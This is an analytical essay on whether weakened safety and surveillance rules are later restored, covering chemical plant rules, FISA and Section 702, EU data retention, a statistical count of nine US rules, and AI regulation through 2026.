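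Britain offers a partial test of the procedural explanation. After Britain left the EU, Parliament could have repealed the British version of the Seveso rules by a simple majority, but it kept them. By then companies had been subject to such rules for more than 30 years. British support for the rules also came from a disaster at home, the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, which killed 28 workers. The American program of 1996 has lasted for similar reasons, and in both countries the duties that survived were the ones companies had already learned to meet.

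Enforcement weakened despite the directives. In France, inspections of industrial sites that need an environmental permit fell from about 30,000 in 2006 to about 18,000 in 2018. In September 2019, a fire at a Lubrizol plant in Rouen, which was subject to the strictest Seveso duties, burned thousands of tons of chemicals and spread soot across northern France. The government then promised to increase inspections by 50%.

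## Surveillance: limits after scandals, powers after attacks

A scandal about spying on citizens tends to produce limits on the state, while a terrorist attack tends to produce new powers, which usually loosen those limits. Both kinds of law aim to prevent harm, but people disagree about what it means for a rule to return. A civil-liberties lawyer means that agents need a court's permission again, while an intelligence official means that agents can collect intelligence again. Limits and powers therefore need separate counts, since the same event can restore one and weaken the other.

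### The 1978 court order requirement

Until 1978 no American statute set out when the president needed a court's permission to wiretap for national security. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that wiretaps on domestic organizations required a warrant, but it left open whether wiretaps on foreign powers and their agents did, according to *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021), a legal history for Congress. After newspapers reported illegal spying at home, the Senate set up a committee in 1975 under Frank Church of Idaho to investigate. The Church Committee found that agencies had watched Americans for decades because of their political views. The FBI had wiretapped Martin Luther King Jr., and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had obtained copies of millions of telegrams.

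Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone line or account to be tapped. *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the special court that Congress created to hear these requests. The FISA court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Unlike a judge issuing a criminal warrant, a FISA judge mainly asks whom the target works for. The probable-cause requirement is still law after 48 years, although presidents and Congress have made large exceptions to it.

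### Loosening after September 11

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and added a related power in 2004. It put expiry dates on three of the most disputed changes:

- Business records (section 215). The FBI had been able to demand records only from carriers, lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, and only with specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign agent. It could now demand "any tangible things" by stating that they were for an intelligence or terrorism investigation.
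- Roving wiretaps (section 206). The court could order companies it had not named to help, so that a wiretap could follow a target who kept changing phones.
- The "lone wolf" power. The government could wiretap a foreigner engaged in terrorism without linking that person to any group.

The lone-wolf power came from a failure in August 2001. FBI agents were holding Zacarias Moussaoui, whom they suspected of planning to attack with an airliner, and wanted to search his laptop. The FBI decided that it could not show he worked for a foreign group, so it never asked the court. Critics said an ordinary criminal warrant would have been enough. Liu notes that the Justice Department acknowledged in 2009 that it had never used the new power.

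President Bush also secretly bypassed the 1978 law by having the NSA collect some international communications without court orders. Newspapers revealed the program in December 2005, and the administration then asked the FISA court to approve it. In January 2007 the court let the government choose its own targets within set limits, but when the order came up for renewal in May, the court insisted on judging each target itself. This restored the original limit for about three months. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and in August Congress passed the Protect America Act, which removed the need for individual orders when the target was abroad. That law expired in February 2008, and in July Congress replaced it with a longer-lasting law that included Section 702.

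Section 702 shifted the court's review from individual targets to procedures. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what the agencies collect. If the court approves the rules, the agencies pick targets themselves for up to a year and order American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' communications. Targets must be foreigners whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad, but if a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can search the database for Americans by name or email address without a warrant.

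Scandals do not always lead to limits. After the Bush surveillance program was exposed, Congress responded by legalizing much of it.

### Snowden and the 2015 limits

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the government was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records listed numbers, dates, times and durations, but not what people said. The NSA had started collecting them soon after the 2001 attacks, and from 2006 it relied on section 215 orders. Congress had tightened that section in 2006 to cover only records "relevant" to an investigation, but the government argued that all the records were relevant because some might be of terrorists' calls.

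The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 had never authorized the program.

The three Patriot-era powers lapsed on June 1, 2015, because Senate leaders did not have the votes to extend them unchanged. The next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored them with new limits. Each request for records had to name something specific, such as a person, account or device, so the government could no longer ask for all records from Verizon or from a zip code. Phone companies kept the call records, and the NSA could ask for those connected to a suspect's number. If Alice had called Bob, and Bob had called Charles, an order naming Alice's number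 could produce both calls.

The replacement worked badly. In 2018 the NSA announced that it had deleted three years of call records because companies had sent some it had no right to receive, and by 2019 it had stopped using the system. The oversight board found in February 2020 that the system had cost about $100 million and had given the FBI new information only twice.

The USA FREEDOM Act did not require a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans' information, although Snowden's documents had also publicized that program.

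### The expiry of 2020

On March 11, 2020, the House passed a bill to renew the three powers, end the phone-records system and stop the FBI from using section 215 to get location data. EFF, a digital rights group that wanted stronger reforms, complained that the House had skipped committee review and allowed no floor amendments. The Senate did not pass the bill in time, and the powers expired on March 15.

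Two days later John Thune, a Republican Senate leader, listed renewal as one of the Senate's three priorities for the week, alongside two coronavirus measures, according to the Congressional Record's *FISA* (2020). The Senate passed an amended bill in May. By then President Trump was threatening a veto; the FBI had used error-filled FISA applications to wiretap his former campaign adviser. House leaders dropped the vote and asked for negotiations with the Senate, but no agreement followed. Congress has not restored the powers.

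When these powers expired, the older limits returned. A Justice Department letter to two senators quotes the sunset clause, under which the sections on records and roving wiretaps again read as they did on October 25, 2001, the day before the Patriot Act became law. The FBI once more needs specific facts about the person whose records it wants, and it can demand them from only four kinds of business. The reinstatement was unusually exact, and it required no new vote in Congress because the sunset clause already provided for it.

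In practice the change is smaller than the text suggests. The lapsed powers still apply to investigations that began before the expiry date, and to offenses committed before it. An investigation of a long-lived terrorist group could have been open for years before that date, so the FBI may be able to keep using the old powers against the group for a long time. Agencies can also buy some kinds of personal data from commercial brokers.

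### What happened to Section 702 in 2026

Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, with short extensions in between. The closest fight came in 2024, when an amendment requiring a warrant before agents search for Americans' communications failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The final law, passed that April, extended Section 702 for two years instead of the usual five or six.

The law both limited and expanded the program. FBI agents now need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval to search its data for an American, and the deputy director's approval if that person is a politician or journalist. It also permanently banned the collection of messages that only mention a target. But it let the government use Section 702 against drug trafficking and required more businesses to help with surveillance, including many firms with access to communications equipment.

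House Intelligence Committee Democrats credit the 2024 law with more than 50 reforms in a fact sheet, while Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the law vastly expanded the program's potential reach. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to official figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The law probably explains only part of the fall, because it largely codified approval procedures that the FBI had already adopted. Goitein adds that the FBI failed to record some searches, so the true totals may be much higher.

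The two-year term ended on April 20, 2026. Trump wanted an 18-month extension without changes, but Republicans concerned about privacy helped defeat both that plan and a five-year version (Michigan Public, 2026). Congress passed a stopgap to April 30. The House then approved a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up (The Washington Times, 2026). A second stopgap moved the deadline to June 12. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and Democratic support collapsed (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). On June 11 the House failed to pass another short extension.

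Section 702 ceased to be law the next day, along with the rest of the part of FISA that contained it, but collection did not stop. Orders already in force continue until they expire, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), and the FISA court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. The Brennan Center calculates that the agencies can continue collecting until March 17, 2027.

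Companies could refuse to cooperate, but they would probably lose in court. The FISA court faced a similar refusal after the Protect America Act expired in 2008 and held that it could still enforce orders issued under that law.

This cushion eased the pressure on Congress. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no hurry a month after the lapse. The November midterm elections changed the timing by giving Democrats control of both chambers from January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supports the program and wants to renew it before the new members arrive. Otherwise, he predicts "a very different 702", according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). One plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. More than 25 civil-liberties groups objected to this plan on November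 12, and the question was still open in mid-November.

The government's main argument is that Section 702 is hard to replace. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that, according to officials, more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the program. That figure measures how much the agencies use the program, not how much intelligence they would lose without it. The number of targets is clearer evidence. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 in 2025, and after March they would generally need a court order for each one, with evidence that the person works for a foreign power. Many of those targets would not meet that test.

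Opponents of a simple renewal mostly want to keep the program but require a warrant for searches about Americans. Officials reply that agents usually run such searches early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence for a warrant. A federal court in New York ruled in early 2025 that the Constitution generally requires a warrant for these searches, though it let prosecutors keep the evidence in that case because agents had acted in good faith.

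In June, shortly before the lapse, Republican Senate committee chairs Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Some of the surveillance would then rest again on the president's own authority, as the Bush program did when it began.

### Which limits came back

| Limit | How it weakened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
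| Individual court order to wiretap people inside the United States for intelligence | Bush's secret program bypassed it for some calls | In force |
| Individual court order to collect a foreign target's messages from American companies | Congress removed it in 2007 and again in 2008 | Not back, but due to return in March 2027 if Congress does nothing |
| Specific facts about a person before the FBI demands that person's business records | The Patriot Act removed it | Back since 2020, except for older cases |
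| Wiretap orders that name each company that must help | The Patriot Act loosened it | Back since 2020, except for older cases |
| No bulk collection of domestic phone records | The NSA ignored it from 2001 | Back since 2015 |

The table omits a warrant requirement for searching Section 702 data because Congress has never imposed one in national security cases. Supporters see such a requirement as a return to the principle of 1978, but in a strict count it would be a new rule.

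Limits on domestic surveillance have recovered better than limits on surveillance of foreign targets, probably in part because domestic surveillance directly affects American voters and their representatives, while foreigners abroad have no vote and few defenders in Congress. A power is also easier to end once a weaker substitute has replaced it. By 2020 the phone-records system had produced little for the money spent on it, and even the House bill to renew section 215 would have ended it.

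### How sunset clauses worked

Congress has extended the three Patriot-era powers nine times and Section 702 seven times. Only four of those 16 extensions, in 2006, 2015, 2018 and 2024, came with significant changes. The ten extensions that lasted a year or less left the powers unchanged. Four of the six longer ones changed them, and the other two, in 2011 and 2012, came before Snowden's disclosures.

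So an expiry date often forced lawmakers to revise the law, but usually after one or more short delays. The changes did not always limit surveillance. In 2024, for example, Congress widened the duty on companies. Congress can also remove the expiry date. The Patriot Act put one on 16 of its surveillance provisions, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

| Power | Lapsed | What followed |
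|---|---|---|
| Protect America Act | February 2008 | Back in July 2008 in revised form, as Section 702 |
| Records, roving wiretaps and lone wolf | June 1, 2015 | Back the next day with new limits |
| The same three powers | March 15, 2020 | Not back |
| Section 702 | June 12, 2026 | Undecided |

Both of the lapsed powers that returned did so within six months. In a similar case, an interim EU law of 2021 let email and messaging companies scan for images of child sexual abuse despite privacy rules. It expired in April 2026, and in July the EU approved a regulation that allowed scanning to resume, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026). These cases are few, but they resemble the referendum studies, in which supporters who reversed a defeat mostly did so early.

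The American record gives some support to both Romano and Coffee in their dispute over expiry dates for crisis laws. Romano can point to the revisions of 2006 and 2015, and Coffee to the lapses of 2020 and 2026. But the opponents of these surveillance laws were lawmakers from both parties who cared about privacy, not an industry protecting its profits, and the law that expired gave the government power over citizens. Someone who wants strong limits on the state therefore has good reason to support sunset clauses for surveillance powers and oppose them for rules on chemical plants.

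The record probably makes surveillance powers look less durable than they are, because Congress put expiry dates on the ones it trusted least. The 14 permanent provisions have drawn much less attention. Much of the expansion after 2001 has outlasted the emergency, as in Higgs's ratchet.

### The EU Data Retention Directive

Europe's main surveillance law of the same period had no expiry date, and a court struck it down. Bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people in March 2004, and bombs on London's transport system killed 52 in July 2005. In March 2006 the EU adopted the Data Retention Directive, which required every member state to make phone and internet companies store records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The directive did not cover the content of messages.

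National courts objected first, including Germany's constitutional court, which struck down the German version in 2010. On April 8, 2014, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive in a case brought partly by Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but found that the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to any crime, and set no clear limits on who could see the records. Because the court relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, lawmakers could not fix the problem by passing the same text again with better procedure.

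Individual countries brought back the duty to keep records anyway. In July 2014 Britain passed an emergency law in four days, and in 2016 it replaced that law with a permanent one. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2016 that EU law forbids member states to make companies keep everyone's records, even to fight serious crime. In 2020 it allowed an exception for a serious and current threat to national security, if the order is limited in time. France has used that exception since 2021, ordering retention for a year at a time and renewing the order. Germany passed a new law in 2015, but its regulator suspended enforcement in 2017, just before companies had to comply, and the Court of Justice ruled against the law in 2022.

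Belgium has repeated this cycle most often. Its constitutional court annulled one data retention law in 2015 and the next in 2021, and parliament passed a third in 2022. After five legal challenges to the third law, the constitutional court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. On September 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU court's judges, concluded that several of the law's rules break EU law, according to that court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). The Belgian law lets companies store a very broad set of records without properly separating the different types, and in some cases lets them decide what to keep and for how long.

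Szpunar also suggested how a fourth version might survive in court. Under strict conditions, a country could require companies to keep everyone's records if they stored each type of data separately for the whole storage period, so that nobody could combine them to reconstruct a person's private life. His opinion does not bind the court, but if the judges accept it, governments would regain much of the coverage they lost in 2014, with technical safeguards that the original directive did not require.

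## Counting the cases

Nobody appears to have published how often weakened safety rules return. The case histories from banking, telecoms, chemicals and surveillance allow a rough count across nine American rules, with outcomes as of early December 2026.

We count each rule once. We measure the time from its first big loss to the date a government adopts the returning rule, even if companies don't have to comply until later. For Glass-Steagall, the first big loss is the 1999 repeal, although the Fed had been loosening the law since 1987. For net neutrality, it is the 2014 court ruling. For the surveillance limits, we count a new scandal in place of a new disaster.

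| Rule | Adopted, weakened | Instrument | Second disaster | Outcome | Trigger of the return | Time to return | In force now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-Steagall separation | 1933, 1999 | Statute | Yes, 2008 crisis | Replaced (Volcker rule, 2010) | Disaster | 10 years 8 months | Yes, trimmed |
| Mid-sized bank standards | 2010, 2018 | Statute and Fed rules | Yes, SVB in 2023 | Not returned | | 8 years 6 months so far | |
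| Net neutrality | 2010, 2014 | FCC rule | No | Reinstated (2015) | FCC tried a new legal basis | 1 year 1 month | No |
| Katrina backup power | 2007, 2008 | FCC rule | Yes, 2012 storms | Replaced (911 rule, 2013) | Disaster | 5 years | Yes |
| Chemical accident rule | 2017, 2019 | EPA rule | Yes, Port Neches in 2019 | Reinstated (2024) | Change of party | 4 years 3 months | Yes, but EPA has proposed a rollback |
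| CFATS | 2006, 2023 | Statute with an expiry date | No | Not returned | | 3 years 4 months so far | |
| Oil-train brakes | 2015, 2018 | Transportation Department rule | Yes, East Palestine in 2023 | Not returned | | 8 years 2 months so far | |
| Offshore well control | 2016, 2019 | Interior Department rule | No | Replaced in part (2023) | Change of party | 4 years 3 months | Probably |
| Surveillance limits | 1978, 2001 | Statute | Yes, Snowden in 2013 | Replaced in part (2015) | Scandal and an expiry date | 13 years 7 months | Yes |

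Several entries are debatable. The Port Neches plant exploded after EPA's administrator had signed the rollback but before the agency published it. East Palestine counts as a second disaster for the brake rule even though that rule would not have covered the train. The surveillance row combines several limits, and the one on collecting foreign targets' messages has not come back. If only cell sites count, the Katrina rule never returned at the federal level.

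Two surveillance powers belong in a separate list, because they gave the government more freedom:

- The Patriot Act powers over business records, roving wiretaps and "lone wolf" suspects lapsed in March 2020. Congress has not restored them.
- The EU's Data Retention Directive ended in April 2014, when the Court of Justice annulled it. The EU has not replaced it, though several countries have passed their own versions.

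Adding the powers to the main count would record some events twice, with opposite results, because the 2020 lapse also restored two of the old limits. Section 702 lapsed only in June 2026, so it is too early to classify.

### From counts to rates

Six of the nine rules (67 percent) came back in some form. Only two, net neutrality and the chemical accident rule, came back with substantially the same duties, so the rate of full reinstatement is 22 percent. Five of the six rules that returned (83 percent) are still in force.

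A second disaster struck in six of the nine cases, and four of those six rules returned, again 67 percent. Two of the three rules without a second disaster also returned, so this sample gives no sign that a new disaster makes a return more likely. New disasters or scandals helped bring back three of the six rules that returned. The chemical rule came back because of a change of party, not because of Port Neches.

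Those three returns (the Volcker rule, the 911 rule and the 2015 surveillance limits) took between five and almost 14 years. All were narrower than what governments had removed, and all are still in force. The three returns that came about through politics or a second legal attempt took between one and just over four years and included both full reinstatements. One of the three is no longer in force, and EPA has proposed to undo much of another. Birkland's theory would explain how quickly governments respond to a disaster, but not why rules that return after one seem to last. They may last because a narrower rule gives companies less to fight. With three cases in each group, the pattern could also be chance.

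### How uncertain the rates are

Nine cases can't pin down a rate. If the true return rate were 50 percent, a random set of nine rules would still contain six or more returns about a quarter of the time. The Jeffreys method expresses this uncertainty as a range. It starts from a mild assumption about the rate, worth about as much as one extra case that came out half returned and half not. It then gives more weight to the rates that make the observed result likely. With *k* returns among *n* rules,

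weight on a possible rate *p* ∝ *p*^(*k* − 1/2) × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k* − 1/2).

This curve is a Beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1/2 and *n* − *k* + 1/2. Cutting off 2.5 percent of the area under the curve at each end leaves a 95 percent interval. For six returns among nine rules, the parameters are 6.5 and 3.5, and the interval runs from 35 to 90 percent.

The more familiar textbook formula, which adds and subtracts a margin of error, works badly for small samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that for 12 tosses of a fair coin, the formula's "95 percent" interval contains the true rate only 85 percent of the time. When every case in a sample comes out the same way, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if five returns out of five proved that every rule returns. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues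 recommend the Jeffreys interval or the similar Wilson interval.

The next table gives the four rates, with their intervals in brackets, and two alternative calculations. The middle column counts a rule as returned only if its main duties have taken effect. This removes the chemical accident rule from the returns, because most of its disputed duties start in May 2027. The last column leaves out net neutrality, the one rule that did not respond to a disaster or scandal.

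| Rate | Main count | Duties must have taken effect | Without net neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any return | 6 of 9: 67% (35–90%) | 5 of 9: 56% (25–83%) | 5 of 8: 63% (29–88%) |
| Full reinstatement | 2 of 9: 22% (5–54%) | 1 of 9: 11% (1–41%) | 1 of 8: 13% (1–45%) |
| Return after a second disaster | 4 of 6: 67% (29–92%) | 3 of 6: 50% (17–83%) | 4 of 6: 67% (29–92%) |
| Returns still in force | 5 of 6: 83% (44–98%) | 4 of 5: 80% (37–98%) | 5 of 5: 100% (62–100%) |

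The intervals are so wide that neither change matters much statistically. In all three columns, though, full reinstatement is much rarer than return in some form.

Counting only the rules that came back within five years lowers the return rate more. Eight of the nine rules lost their main duties at least five years ago, and three of those eight came back within five years (38 percent, 12–71 percent). The replacement for the Katrina rule missed the five-year limit by at most a few weeks.

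Two entries could change before the end of the year. On December 10, the Fed is due to vote on making more mid-sized banks count unrealized bond losses. If it approves the change, a generous coder would call that a replacement, and the return rate would rise to seven in nine. If EPA also finishes its chemical rollback, one more return will have failed.

### Why famous cases mislead

The intervals measure only the luck of the draw in a random sample, and nobody drew these nine rules at random. They are cases that journalists, lawyers and scholars have written about, and a rule that disappears and returns attracts attention twice. A correction is easy if we know how much more likely a returned rule is to become well known:

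true odds of return = observed odds ÷ *v*,

where *v* is the number of times as likely a returned rule is to be noticed as one that stayed dead. The observed odds are six to three, or 2. If returned rules are twice as likely to be noticed, the true odds are 1 and the true rate is 50 percent. If they are four times as likely, the rate is 33 percent. The bias could also run the other way for some cases. The brake rule is well known largely because it had not returned when a train derailed in East Palestine.

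State laws on motorcycle helmets are a useful check because every state is in the record, famous or not. They are safety rules, though they didn't follow any one disaster. Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer (2000), in *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal in Arkansas and Texas*, give the history of each state's law up to 1999. A 1966 act of Congress let the Transportation Department withhold highway money from states that did not require helmets for all riders, and by 1975 the number of states with such laws had reached 47. Congress removed the penalty that year. Between 1976 and 1983, 29 states repealed their laws or limited them to certain riders, mostly the young. (The report's text says 28, but its appendix lists 29.)

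Six of the 29 states, or 21 percent (9–38 percent), later restored a law for all riders. That is almost the same as the 22 percent rate of full reinstatement among the nine famous rules. Another five added or widened a narrower requirement, mainly for young riders. If those count as replacements, 11 of the 29 laws, or 38 percent (22–56 percent), returned in some form, well below the 67 percent in the main count.

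The biggest difference is in speed. Louisiana, the quickest of the six, took five years and three months, and the others took 11 to 14 years. None of the 29 states restored its full law within five years (0–8 percent), compared with three of the eight famous rules, though one of the three returned only partially. The helmet record also contradicts the expectation, drawn from the referendum studies, that most returns come soon after a defeat. But state legislatures pass helmet laws, while several of the famous rules belong to federal agencies, which can act without a new law when the presidency changes hands.

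Only three of the six restored helmet laws, those in Maryland, Oregon and Washington, have lasted without a break. Texas repealed its law again in 1997. Louisiana did so in 1999, then brought the law back once more in 2004. Nebraska loosened its law from 2024. According to the National Safety Council's *Motorcycle Helmets*, 17 states required helmets for all riders in April 2026.

The federal funding penalty seems to have made a large difference. While it was in place, four states dropped their laws. Michigan, Kansas and Oklahoma restored theirs within about six years, but Illinois, whose supreme court had declared the law unconstitutional, did not. Kansas and Oklahoma repealed theirs again in 1976, the year after Congress removed the penalty.

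Texas and Arkansas both repealed their laws in 1997 and have not restored them, even though more motorcycle operators died afterward. Preusser and colleagues found that operator deaths in Texas rose by 31 percent between 1996, the last full year of the law, and 1998, the first full year without it. In Arkansas they rose by 21 percent, though only from 19 to 23. These deaths happened one or two at a time, which made them much less visible than a disaster that kills as many people in a day.

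Rules that Congress struck down under the Congressional Review Act offer a second check, since they also form a complete list. The Congressional Research Service found that two of the first 17 were reissued, or 12 percent (3–33 percent). Counting the FCC's 2024 order on data breaches raises the rate to 18 percent (5–40 percent). These rates should be low, because the act bars close copies and few of the 17 rules were about safety.

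### Nine rules from one country

All nine rules are American. In the two foreign cases from the earlier history, Germany restored its nuclear phase-out within a year and Britain never revived the Bubble Act. Adding both would give seven returns among 11 rules, or 64 percent (35–86 percent), which hardly changes the result. But these cases are famous too, and they are weak evidence of what happens to ordinary safety rules in countries like Japan or Brazil.

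The American cases are also linked, although the interval method assumes that they are independent. Four of the nine rules were weakened under the first Trump administration. Only two of them returned, on chemical accidents and offshore wells, and both did so under Biden. If Trump had won the 2020 election, those two probably would not have returned when they did, and the count would have been four in nine instead of six. Because two of the six returns probably depended on one election, the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals suggest.

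The coding is another source of error. Two people coding the cases separately might well disagree about whether the Volcker rule replaced Glass-Steagall, or whether one row can represent all the surveillance limits, as the paired readers in the gun-law study often did.

### The rules that nobody weakened

The count excludes rules that have never been weakened. Europe's Seveso rules on chemical plants are the clearest example, and most of the American chemical program of 1996 is another. Excluding them is correct for measuring how often weakened rules return, but it is a mistake to use that rate to predict what will happen to a new rule.

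Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments left one rule alone for each of the nine weakened rules. Then 14 of the 18 rules, or 78 percent, are in force today, made up of the nine untouched rules and five that were weakened and returned. If there are three untouched rules for each weakened one, the share is 32 of 36, or 89 percent. The return rate among the weakened rules is 67 percent in both examples.

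Some evidence suggests that untouched rules are common. The Supreme Court justified *Loper Bright* partly by saying that agencies kept reversing their own readings of the law. Bressman and Stack (2025) tested that claim in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* by following agency rules that the D.C. Circuit had upheld under *Chevron*. They found that agencies seldom reversed the readings the court had approved. Vanderbilt Law School's summary, *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*, puts the sample at 96 decisions between 2004 and 2024, a period with four administrations and several changes of party. Net neutrality is therefore a poor guide to what agencies usually do. However, the study covers only rules that survived a court challenge. An agency can also weaken a rule without changing its reading of the statute, as EPA did with the chemical accident rule.

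A better count would start from a list that somebody compiled without knowing which rules came back. For statutes, the 89 major repeals that Ragusa and Birkhead gathered would be a good starting point, and a researcher could follow each one for 20 years. That list still favors famous laws, because they found the repeals in newspapers and reference books. It also leaves out expired laws, court rulings and agency rollbacks, so of the nine rules here only Glass-Steagall would clearly qualify. The researcher would also have to remove repeals of laws made for a war. According to LegBranch, Congress often repeals such laws soon after the war ends, and nobody would expect them to return in peacetime.

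## What has happened to AI rules so far

The main American rule on advanced AI, an executive order, lasted less than 15 months. President Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Since then Colorado has replaced its AI law with a narrower one, the European Union has postponed part of its AI Act, and California has passed a weaker version of a bill that its governor had vetoed. Lawmakers changed most of these rules before companies had to comply with them, so they are harder to classify as lost or returned than the rules on banks or chemical plants.

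### The 2023 executive order

The order's main binding provision was a duty to report. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) told the Commerce Department to make companies disclose their plans for training powerful models and how they protected the models' weights, the numbers that determine what a model produces. Companies also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until Commerce set its own definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed such a cluster would reach the threshold for models in

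10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days.

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defense, so Congress did not have to vote on it. In January 2024 the White House announced that companies now had to report. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the duty permanent, but the administration left office without finishing it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI regulation. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in its note *United States*, expected the new administration to scrutinize the proposal.

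A finished rule would have survived the revocation of Biden's order, as EPA's chemical accident rule did. But if Commerce had finished it after mid-August 2024, about nine months after the order, the next Congress could have cancelled it under the Congressional Review Act.

The order ended because of an election. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it on the ground that it stifled innovation. In Foster's terms, the order had a small *β*. It gave no industry a financial reason to defend it.

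### What survived, and what came back in 2026

The government continued testing AI models after the revocation. Under Biden, the Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept the testing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements with major developers that focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The companies had already accepted this testing, which is probably part of why it continued.

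On June 2, 2026, 16 months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed his own order on advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, though the focus has moved from AI safety to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The table compares the two orders, using the White House's text of the newer one, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

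| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every company above a computing threshold | Developers that volunteer |
| Which models | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those above a classified level of skill at cyberattacks |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it |
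| Which risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence operations and models that copy themselves | Cyberattacks |

The 2026 order also rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory license or approval for new models. Only binding rules count as safety rules here, so the order is not a return, although it restored some of the 2023 order's functions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the voluntary approach leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part.

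A legal note on Mondaq attributes Trump's new AI executive order to advances in AI capabilities. Lobbying weakened the order before Trump signed it. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in late May, then canceled it after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and others. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed version cut that to 30.

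Agencies finished the voluntary framework by early August, but the White House did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only companies that might take part would know the details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how demanding the framework is or which companies follow it.

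The government did compel an AI company to restrict its models that summer, under a different power. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic said that the government had told it to stop any foreign national from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The government has not published the directive, which Anthropic described as an export control, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In November Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, for general use. The directive was not a rule, because it applied to one company's models, but it suggests that the government can restrict a model quickly without a new AI law.

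### California and New York settle for less

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, arguing that it singled out the largest models even though smaller ones could be as dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* reports that the veto came after fierce industry opposition.

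Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It uses the same computing threshold, and most of its duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It has no outside audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a dangerous model.

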